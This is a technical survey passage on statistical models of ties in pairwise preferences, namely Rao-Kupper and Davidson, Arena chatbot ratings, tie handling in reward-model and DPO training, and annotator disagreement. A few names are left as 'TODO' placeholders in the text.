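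Rao and Kupper illustrated their model with an experiment from the 1950s in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, and Davidson used the same experiment. Each secretary judged all ten pairs on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and 43 of the 300 answers were "no preference". Agresti later fitted the seven-answer version of the threshold model to the same data and estimated a threshold of 0.37, which implies an 18% chance of a tie between two equally good ribbons.

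The model fit well. On the most lopsided pair, 26 secretaries preferred one ribbon, one preferred the other and three had no preference, close to the 2.5 ties the model predicted. On the most even pair, which split 13 to 13, it predicted 5.5 ties and there were four. But 30 answers per pair are a weak test of the assumption. One pair that split 21 to 3 had six ties, more than the even pair. Agresti also warns that the standard analysis treats all the answers as independent, although the same secretaries judged the different pairs.

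### Different thresholds for different pairs

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both models to 1,374,996 Arena votes comparing 129 chatbots in 3,455 different pairings. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. That is close to the share for Arena's "tie" button alone, so the data probably leave out "both are bad" votes.

The original models, with one tie parameter for the whole site, predicted wins fairly well and ties badly. Ameli and colleagues compared the predicted and actual numbers of wins and ties for each pairing, giving more weight to pairings with more votes. The typical error for ties was 104 votes for Rao–Kupper and 110 for Davidson, compared with about 50 for wins in both models.

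They then let the tie parameter vary between pairings. Fitting a separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairings would have captured noise along with the pattern, so they calculated each parameter by adding a contribution from each of the two chatbots. They had considered multiplying the contributions, but a low value for one chatbot would then have suppressed ties in all its pairings. The most flexible version used 20 numbers to describe each chatbot's ties and cut the typical error on ties to about 17 votes under either model.

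Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but by this measure it is about sixfold, and it was measured on the same votes they used to estimate the parameters. They also tested the models on a random held-out tenth of the votes. With ten numbers per chatbot, the error on ties fell by roughly half, from 67 to 32 for Rao–Kupper and from 70 to 31 for Davidson. With 20, the gain disappeared because the model had 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairings and was fitting noise.

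The result on the held-out votes is good evidence that one threshold doesn't fit every pairing. Two pairings with the same difference in strength can have quite different tie rates, likely in part because some chatbots are more alike than others. Two versions of the same chatbot may often give nearly identical answers, which are harder to choose between than answers from two equally strong chatbots with different styles. The prompts may also differ between pairings, since not all chatbots were on the site at the same time.

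Beyond predicting ties, the extra parameters make little difference. The average loss per vote, which covers wins, losses and ties together, was 1.0095 for the original Rao–Kupper model and 1.0050 for the version with 20 numbers per chatbot, an improvement of less than half a percent. The original Davidson model's loss was 1.0100, so the two original models are nearly level even with more than a million votes. Across all 30 models that Ameli and colleagues tried, including plain Bradley–Terry, any two rankings agreed on the order of at least 98% of chatbot pairs. The handling of ties therefore matters little for a leaderboard, but predicting when people will call a tie takes more than one parameter.

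Statisticians are still adding to this family of models, for instance in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025).

### Draws and easy questions

Tang and colleagues asked whether a draw between two chatbots is evidence of equal ability. They used three sets of votes from Arena: 106,000 votes on 55 text chatbots, 24,000 on 13 systems that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that can read images.

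Tang and colleagues' main experiment tested four rating systems: Elo and Glicko-2, which come from chess, an online version of Bradley–Terry, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. For each vote in order, a system predicted a win, loss or draw from the current ratings, then updated them with the actual result. They ran every system once normally and once without updating the ratings after a draw, though the systems still had to predict the draws in the second run.

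Ignoring draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. On average, accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search data went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the benefit didn't come from making fewer updates. The ratings that ignored draws were also better at predicting draws.

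A draw on an easy question can distort an Elo rating. Elo changes a rating by a fixed number of points, $K$, multiplied by the difference between the actual result and the expected one, and it counts a draw as half a win. A chatbot rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. Suppose the two are asked a question too easy to show which is stronger, both correctly answer that water boils at 100°C, and the voter calls a draw. The higher-rated chatbot loses $0.26K$ points, slightly more than the $0.24K$ it would have gained from a win.

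Draws may still carry information, because the experiment's result may partly reflect how these systems use them. Suppose Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ is exactly right and A is twice as strong as B. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 61% of the points, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give a strength ratio of about 1.6:1 instead of 2:1. Ignoring the draws removes that distortion. TrueSkill, which has a draw margin much like Rao and Kupper's threshold, gained the least from ignoring draws, which fits this explanation. But Glicko-2 has no such margin and gained only slightly more, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

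Tang and colleagues found that draws are over a third more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated 0 out of 5 for difficulty or subjectivity. Most other ratings made no clear difference, but the most subjective prompts were more likely to produce a winner, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing. If voters often pressed "tie" because they were torn between answers to subjective questions, one would expect more draws on these prompts.

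In the 10% of votes where the two chatbots' ratings were furthest apart, draws were only 4–11% less likely. In the other votes, the rating gap made almost no difference to how often draws occurred.

The two models don't predict a strong link either, except for very uneven pairs, so this result doesn't clearly contradict them. The table shows how the chance of a draw falls in each model as the match becomes less even. Both are set so that evenly matched chatbots draw 35% of the time, about the rate in these datasets.

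| Stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes | Chance of a draw, Rao–Kupper | Chance of a draw, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 75% | 30% | 32% |
| 90% | 19% | 24% |

Even when one chatbot wins three quarters of the decisive votes against another, the models lower the chance of a draw by only three to five percentage points. Many Arena matches are probably closer than that. In Tang and colleagues' normal runs, the Bradley–Terry ratings picked the right winner in 61% of the decisive votes on the text data, 65% on the search data and 70% on the image data. They sorted the rating gaps by percentile, which doesn't show how lopsided the matches with the widest gaps were. If the stronger chatbot typically won 75% of the decisive votes in those matches, the small drop in ties they found is roughly what Davidson's model predicts, but if it won 90%, the drop is much too small for either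 model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a far steeper decline in ties on Arena, so this part of Tang and colleagues' conclusion is less secure than their finding about easy questions.

### From chatbots to single responses

Arena rates whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores single responses. When a strong chatbot and a weak one give the same answer to an easy question, a model of chatbot ratings assigns a tie a low probability because their ratings are far apart. A reward model gives the identical answers the same score, and under both Rao–Kupper and Davidson a tie is most likely when the scores are equal.

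Tang and colleagues' results therefore bear on reward models only indirectly. Once each response has its own score, much of the apparent effect of easy questions in chatbot ratings may turn out to come from the two responses having similar scores. Testing that would require comparing tie rates with the margins between individual responses. Ameli and colleagues' finding has the same limit, because some of the variation in their thresholds may exist only because one rating covers a chatbot's answers to all kinds of questions.

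Even with perfect scores for every response, the threshold for declaring a tie would vary with the annotator and the pair. A chemist will notice a difference between two answers about reaction rates that most people would miss, so the chemist's threshold is lower. Two long answers about contract law are harder to compare than two short ones about the weather, so their threshold is higher. A single tie parameter sets one compromise threshold for all of these cases. If half of the evenly matched pairs in a dataset tie 10% of the time and the other half 60%, the best single value gives a 35% tie rate for all of them, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

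### What one tie parameter can represent

A single tie parameter works well in the case Rao and Kupper had in mind, where people of similar ability judge similar items and miss small differences. It captures how often they call a tie and, at least roughly, how ties become rarer as the difference between items grows.

The Rao–Kupper model has no good way to describe an annotator who sees a large difference between two responses and still can't choose. For example, an annotator torn between blunt and gentle feedback on a short story can easily tell the two apart. To fit this tie, the fitting procedure can move the two scores closer together, which treats the responses as nearly equal. It can also raise the threshold, but this makes ties more likely on every other pair, as if all the annotators had become less perceptive. A separate threshold for this pair would fit the tie better but wouldn't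 explain it, because the same high threshold would also fit two responses that are very hard to tell apart.

Because the formulas depend only on the ratio of the strengths, neither model can represent a "both bad" label, any more than Bradley–Terry can.

A tie can survive a small improvement to one response even when the annotator isn't torn. Take two equal responses with $\theta = 2$ and improve A enough to raise its score by 0.2. Under Rao–Kupper, the chance of a tie barely moves, from 33.3% to 33.0%, even though the simulated annotator has no conflict. The chance of choosing A rises from 33% to 38%, and the chance of choosing B falls from 33% to 29%. With one annotator and one pair, the answer most likely won't change, so anyone who uses thresholds to look for incomparability has to allow for improvements that people fail to notice.

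## How reward-model training discards, splits or learns from ties

Methods for handling ties in reward-model training differ in the loss, if any, that they give a tied pair. The reward margin is $d = r_A - r_B$, and the gradient is the slope of the loss at the current margin. Training lowers the margin when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative, and it pushes harder when the slope is steeper. When an annotator picks A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ and the gradient is $\sigma(d) - 1$, which is negative at every margin.

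### Dropping the pair

Many developers leave tied pairs out. Chen and colleagues quote two examples from 2024 in their paper on DPO with ties. For DPO training of Llama 3, Meta kept only the pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers avoided creating close pairs by having the model write several responses to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the best and the worst.

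A dropped pair adds nothing to the loss, but the trained model may still score its two responses differently. Training on other pairs also changes the margin between the two scores, because responses in those pairs share features with these. Chen and colleagues trained translation models with DPO on clear preferences alone, then tested them on new pairs of nearly equal quality. The models gave most of these pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. In one run, the margins on such pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so strong preferences in both directions mostly canceled out in the average.

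### Half a win each way, or a coin flip

A tie can also count as half a win for each response:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The gradient is positive when A is ahead, negative when B is ahead, and zero only when the scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues used this loss for clips that raters marked as equally good. Leaderboards use it too. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) follows Arena's convention of turning each tied vote into two rows, one win for each chatbot, each with a weight of one half.

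A cruder method is to pick the winner of a tie at random. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(d)$ or $-\log\sigma(-d)$ with equal probability, and the average gradient is again $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. But each random choice pushes the margin $d$ in one direction, and most pairs appear only once in a preference dataset, so the pushes usually don't average out for an individual pair.

Datasets can contain arbitrary winners even if nobody deliberately broke ties at random. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that in a version that names a winner in every pair, 12.1% of the pairs had identical scores. For a prompt asking what Ninette de Valois did professionally, both responses describe a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred.

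Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators choose at random between tied responses when a form has no tie option. They prove that if ties follow the Rao–Kupper model, these random choices shrink the margins that a Bradley–Terry model learns. In the earlier example, A is twice as strong as B and $\theta = 2$, so A wins 50% of the time, B wins 20% and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 65%, and the fitted margin is 0.62 instead of the true 0.69. With $\theta = 5$, ties are much more common and the fitted margin falls to 0.39. Dropping the ties makes the margin too large, as the previous section showed.

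The result depends heavily on the assumption that people guess. If a forced choice only removes the threshold, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true margin, so there is no bias to correct.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) in effect compared counting a tie as half a win for each response with settling it by a coin flip. They used a large reward model to simulate annotators. If the model gave response A an 80% chance of being preferred, a two-way label favored A 80% of the time, while a three-way label favored A 60% of the time and was a tie the other 40%. Settling those ties with a fair coin would give A another 20%, turning the three-way labels back into two-way ones.

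Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small reward models on each kind of label, five times each, and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of pairs in which a reward model should score the better response higher. The half-win labels raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model. On pairs from the same source as the training data, the gain was less than half a percentage point. They also prove that both kinds of label have the same expected loss, so the advantage comes from less noise in a limited dataset.

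### Converting strength labels into numbers

Some datasets record how much better one response is, which gives developers another way to treat close pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use these ratings. Meta tried a margin for Llama 2, NVIDIA scaled the loss for HelpSteer2, and Gunter and colleagues (2024) used soft labels, which replace a definite win with a probability. The table shows the loss when an annotator prefers A, with numbers ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest.

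| Treatment | Loss | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$ | for example, $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Llama 2's "negligibly better/ unsure" label had a margin of zero, so training treated it as an ordinary Bradley–Terry win. When the two scores are equal, the gradient for this label is −0.50, more than half the −0.95 for "significantly better", so even an unsure annotator's choice pushed the scores apart substantially.

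With a soft label $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward margin $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero when the model's predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals $p$. This happens at a margin of 2.94 for $p = 0.95$ and 0.62 for $p = 0.65$. Setting $p$ to one half gives the half-win loss.

Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest giving "slightly better" a numerical value by telling annotators that it means 75% of the population would prefer that response. By the same logic, a tie means that the population would split evenly. Their theory assumes that annotators' labels average out to the population's true split, an idea they call the wisdom of the crowd. This assumption is demanding for ties, because an annotator who is torn over the two pieces of feedback on a short story may have no idea what other people would choose, but the loss still treats the tie as an estimate of 50%.

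### Giving ties their own probability

The fourth approach is to train with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, so that the loss for a tie is minus the logarithm of the tie's probability. With Rao and Kupper's threshold $\eta$,

$$L = -\log\sigma(d - \eta) - \log\sigma(-d - \eta) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term has the gradient $\sigma(d - \eta) - 1$ and the second has $\sigma(d + \eta)$, which add up to

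$$\frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d - \eta) + \sigma(d + \eta) - 1.$$

This is zero at $d = 0$, because $\sigma(-\eta)$ and $\sigma(\eta)$ add up to one. It rises steadily with $d$, so it can't be zero anywhere else. For Davidson's model, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = \frac{e^{d/2} - e^{-d/2}}{2\,(\nu + e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2})},$$

which is also zero only at $d = 0$. The next table compares the gradients. For the two tie models it uses the setting that Chen and colleagues chose, under which two equal responses tie half the time.

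| Reward margin | Half a win each | Rao–Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

The Rao–Kupper loss pulls tied responses together hardest. Its gradient approaches 1 at large margins, while the other two approach one half.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that the Rao–Kupper model adds a threshold to tune, that a five-level scale would need more thresholds, and that a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. Afsharrad and colleagues deal with the tuning by learning the thresholds together with the scores. Their scale has several levels of preference on each side and a middle level for roughly equal responses. If the thresholds are symmetric, the loss for the middle level is exactly the Rao–Kupper tie loss. If they aren't, that loss is lowest when the difference between the two responses'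 scores is midway between the two inner thresholds, which may be slightly away from zero.

### A torn annotator's tie becomes equal scores

Apart from that exception, all of these losses that use ties pull the two scores together. This is correct when an annotator finds the two pieces of feedback on the short story equally good, but it has an odd consequence when the annotator is torn between blunt response A and gentle response B.

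Suppose training has made the two scores equal, and the chatbot then writes A+, which is response A with one more useful remark about the story's timeline. The remark adds 0.2 to the score, so A+ beats B. Under the formula for the ideal outcome of training, with the penalty strength $\beta$ at 0.1, that margin makes A+ about seven times as likely relative to B as it was before. The annotator may be just as torn between A+ and B, but training favors A+ because of a minor detail. If the remark had gone into the gentle response instead, training would have favored gentleness.

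More annotation doesn't solve this. Suppose the annotator also calls a tie between A+ and B, and picks A+ over A. No set of scores can satisfy all three answers, because if A and A+ both have the same score as B, they must have the same score as each other. With half-win labels and equal numbers of each answer, the best fit places B midway between A and A+, 0.76 from each. The model predicts that 68% of picks will favor A+ over B and 68% will favor B over A, although the annotator called both pairs a tie.

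The Rao–Kupper model can fit these three answers. It also places B between A and A+, with B's gap to each smaller than the threshold and the gap between A and A+ larger. But this treats A+ as better than B by too little for the annotator to notice. After reward modeling, reinforcement learning uses only the scores, not the threshold, and A+ still has a higher score than B.

### Does training on ties help?

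Chen and colleagues tested DPO on Chinese-to-English and French-to-English translation, and on summarizing Reddit posts. For the translation data, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the nominal winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and about 800 for French.

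Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse on all three tasks, which supports the common practice of dropping them. Adding them with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss did not make the results worse. The best models trained with these losses performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and drifted less from the starting model.

The reduced drift makes sense because a margin of zero leaves the relative probability of two responses unchanged. Each tie therefore discourages the model from changing that relative probability for one pair.

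Training on ties also made the models better at recognizing them. Chen and colleagues tested this on new Chinese translation pairs, half with a clear winner and half tied, using each model's margins and the Rao–Kupper formula to predict whether a pair was a tie or a win.

| Training, with $\beta$ at 0.1 | Correct on clear pairs | Correct on tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
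| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Guo and colleagues also put the Rao–Kupper model into DPO and call the method TODO. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties. The table gives average scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before this training, Mistral scored 69.3 and Llama 71.1.

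| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beats DPO in all eight comparisons, but the ties seem to contribute little. The largest gap, 4.8 points, is for Mistral with no ties in the data. In that comparison, the methods differ only in that TODO subtracts a threshold of 0.5 from the margin of every win, much as Meta did with larger values for Llama 2. Adding ties raised Mistral's TODO score by about 0.2 points at best, and at 30% ties the score fell by nearly four points, while Llama's score ended up where it had started.

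A further test used human votes from Arena, 17% of which were ties. With a threshold of 0.1, including the ties raised TODO's accuracy on 1,500 decisive votes from 76.8% to 78.5%. At 0.5, the gain was 0.3 points, and at 0.8, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Accuracy measured on 1,500 votes can easily vary by a point by chance, so this is weak evidence that including ties helped.

In these TODO experiments, ties replaced decisive pairs because the size of the training set was fixed. A developer who has already collected some ties instead has to decide whether to add them to the decisive pairs or discard them. Chen and colleagues' experiments are closer to that situation.

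Liu, Pan and colleagues also kept the total fixed, at 32,768 pairs, and raised the share of ties in steps from zero to 100%. Up to 75%, accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend, staying between 75.5% and 77.5% for the Llama model and between 82.4% and 84.9% for the Gemma model. The ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. The researchers measured each model's loss against the probabilities used to generate the simulated labels. Raising the share of ties from zero to a quarter reduced this loss from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

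When every pair was a tie, both models failed. Their loss was 0.693 (ln 2), the same as that of a model that gives every pair a margin of zero. This result is expected from the half-win gradient, since nothing in such a dataset pushes any two scores apart.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested learned thresholds against the three conversions of strength labels. They trained three language models on two NVIDIA datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons. The symmetric threshold model had the best average in seven. In the most favorable case, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the margin loss. In the least favorable, it scored 76.8%, against 80.7% for soft labels.

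The threshold model made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than a plain Bradley–Terry model, and the average margin on errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in margin may exaggerate the improvement, because the method penalizes large thresholds, which tends to keep the scores small as well. A margin of 0.5 may therefore represent a stronger preference in the threshold model than in the Bradley–Terry model.

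In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one level, which can turn a tie into a slight preference and a slight preference into a tie. RewardBench accuracy barely changed, which they attribute to thresholds that adapt to the shifted labels. A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model treats close pairs correctly.

### What counted as a tie in these experiments

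| Study | What counted as a tie |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | The two translations with the closest BLEURT scores |
| Chen and colleagues, summarization | The pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt, according to a model trained with DPO |
| Guo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Identical scores from GPT-4 |
| Guo and colleagues, Arena | A human vote for a tie |
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | A language model's judgment that two responses are equally good |
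| Liu, Pan and colleagues | A simulated "same as" label |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | The middle level of NVIDIA's scale |

None of these studies distinguishes between kinds of tie. Afsharrad and colleagues define their middle level to cover both responses that are about equal and annotators who are unsure. The NVIDIA datasets they use add a third kind, because a zero there comes from averaging the ratings of people who disagreed.

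Most of the other ties are close calls by construction. Two translations with nearly the same BLEURT score should get nearly the same reward, so a loss that does this should work well. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about annotators who are torn. The Arena votes could include some from such people, but they are mixed in with all the other tie votes.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models, rather than human annotators, to judge whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset were equally good. Llama3-70b labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2-72b labeled 3,553. Even the larger number was too small to affect training on the whole dataset, so they built smaller training sets with a higher share of ties. They then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with the Rao–Kupper loss, and compared the results using the language model that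 had not labeled the ties.

The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose. When Llama labelled the data and Qwen judged, it won more than half of the decisive comparisons whenever ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse when Qwen labelled and Llama judged, possibly because Qwen had labelled too many pairs as ties. But the strongest results came from training sets made up largely or entirely of ties, which no developer would use in practice.

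### How often AI judges call ties

Language models now supply many preference labels, and their tie rates depend on how they are asked to judge. In the experiment above, Llama called a tie on about 0.5% of the pairs and Qwen on about 2.2% of the same pairs. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each response separately, Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of about 383,000 pairs. UltraFeedback has different prompts and responses from that experiment, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Ocampo and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it changed the prompt but kept the debate arguments the same.

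Researchers often leave these ties out of their reported results, even in work about ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu let the judges comparing their trained models answer "Neither" or "Both" as well as "A" or "B". The win rates count only clear wins and losses, so they don't show how often the judges rated the two models equal.

Kargi and Salinas keep the ties and add others from inconsistent verdicts by language models. They had eight language models each judge about 25,000 Arena comparisons, grading both responses on six criteria. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because language models often favor whichever response comes first. If swapping the order reversed the verdict, they recorded a tie and counted it as half a win for each side.

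Kargi and Salinas found that such three-way labels gave a good ranking of chatbots but poor estimates of the distances between them. The average error was between 27 and 63 Elo points, depending on the judge. Converting each judge's score difference into a soft label reduced the error to 17.9 points in their main result. They advise against solving the problem by calling more ties, because a small but stable preference between two strong chatbots still helps to rank them.

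Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, treat reversed verdicts differently. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, also in both orders. Their model has only two outcomes, a win for one side or the other, and they leave tie models to future work. To handle the order, they give each judge $k$ a number $b_k$ for how strongly it favors the first response. The chance that the judge prefers item A is

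$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B \pm b_k),$$

with a plus sign when A comes first and a minus sign when B does. If the two scores are equal and $b_k$ is 2, the judge picks whichever item comes first 88% of the time. Kargi and Salinas would usually record a tie for such a pair, whereas Cai and colleagues attribute the reversal to the judge's bias and estimate equal scores. A judge that finds strong reasons on both sides might also let the order decide, and under either method that pair would look the same as one with no real difference between the responses.

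## Disagreement between annotators

Suppose ten annotators compare the blunt and the gentle feedback on the short story, and all ten call a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, their total loss at reward margin $d$ is

$$L = -5\log\sigma(d) - 5\log\sigma(-d).$$

Suppose instead that five of the ten find blunt response A much better and five find gentle response B much better. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same as when all ten call a tie, and in both cases it is lowest at $d = 0$. If the ten who called a tie were indifferent, any of them would accept either response. But a chatbot that always gives one kind of feedback would badly disappoint half of the divided ten.

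Recording the strength of preference doesn't help. The Llama 2 loss subtracts 3 from the difference between the two responses' rewards for each "significantly better" label, but if five such labels favor each response, the loss is still lowest when the rewards are equal.

### What majority voting does to a 6–4 split

If six annotators prefer A and four prefer B, a developer who keeps all ten labels gets a margin of $\ln(6/4) \approx 0.41$, which correctly predicts that 60% prefer A. A developer who takes the majority vote gets one record in which A wins, the same record that a 10–0 vote would produce.

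The distortion grows with the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the blunt response, and a dataset contains many similar pairs.

| Annotators per pair | Majority labels that favor the blunt response | Margin learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

Under majority voting, adding annotators makes a 60% preference look increasingly unanimous, even though more annotators normally give a better estimate of what people want.

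Even when every label is kept, the resulting chatbot is not gentle 40% of the time. With the penalty strength $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of blunt over gentle feedback by about 58. The margin of 0.77 from five-person majorities multiplies them by about 2,100.

Some developers delete divided pairs instead. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the rest as outliers. They then dropped any pair whose remaining judgments spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favoring the first response, the three most similar answers are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair was dropped. The team also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1, because it considered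 these preferences low-confidence and thought they might add noise.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.878 for the remaining 7,118 pairs. Deleting disagreement raises kappa whether the disagreement came from mistakes or from taste, although the team takes the increase as a sign of reliable data.

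### How often annotators disagree, and over what

Zhang and colleagues studied the disagreement itself, using MultiPref and about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, each judged by three to five annotators. The HelpSteer2 pairs included those left out of the original public release because of high disagreement. They treated a one-point difference between two HelpSteer2 scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant preference.

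"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This excludes pairs where annotators had only slight preferences in different directions. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both well short of strong agreement.

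To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because the disagreement over one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
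| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators split over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Other prompts are ambiguous, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). In one response the model described itself as a robust server, while in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input. The large difference in refusals between the datasets is probably due to the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

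Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error. The table supports this, with two caveats. Three of the researchers separately labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The table also covers only diverging pairs. Two responses often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split.

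### Reward models favor one side of a divided pair

A reward model could reflect disagreement by giving a small margin to pairs on which annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models do this. For each dataset, they trained models based on Llama-3-8B, once with combined labels and once with each annotator's label as a separate example, and tested them on 500 new pairs from the same dataset.

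The models favored one response on diverging pairs about as strongly as on agreed ones, even when trained on all the labels. One HelpSteer2 model was trained to predict the combined helpfulness scores, and its predictions for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. The difference was slightly larger, at 1.34, when annotators were more sharply divided, with significant preferences on both sides. It was only 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, so the model distinguished ties to some extent.

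The researchers also tested whether small margins could identify diverging pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to diverge than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. Guessing gives 0.5. All the single-score models they tested, including two large public ones, scored slightly below 0.5, so small margins did not help identify diverging pairs.

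### Hidden context and the Borda count

An ordinary reward model's input doesn't include who made each judgment. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects an annotator's answer but isn't given to the model. Examples are the annotator's identity, the criterion they were told to use and their mood at the time.

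They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks options by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and scores that can take any value.

The Borda count can reverse a 6–4 majority. Suppose the story pair gains a third response, C, which is the gentle response with a mistake about the plot. B gets the highest Borda score if six annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A.

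| Response | Preferred to the other two, on average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 60% | 2 |
| B, gentle | 70% | 1 |
| C, gentle with a mistake | 20% | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry model trained on all the labels gives B the highest score, although six of the ten annotators prefer A to B. All ten prefer B to C, which raises B's score. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A scores highest. How the developer handles disagreement can therefore change which response wins, as well as the size of the margin.

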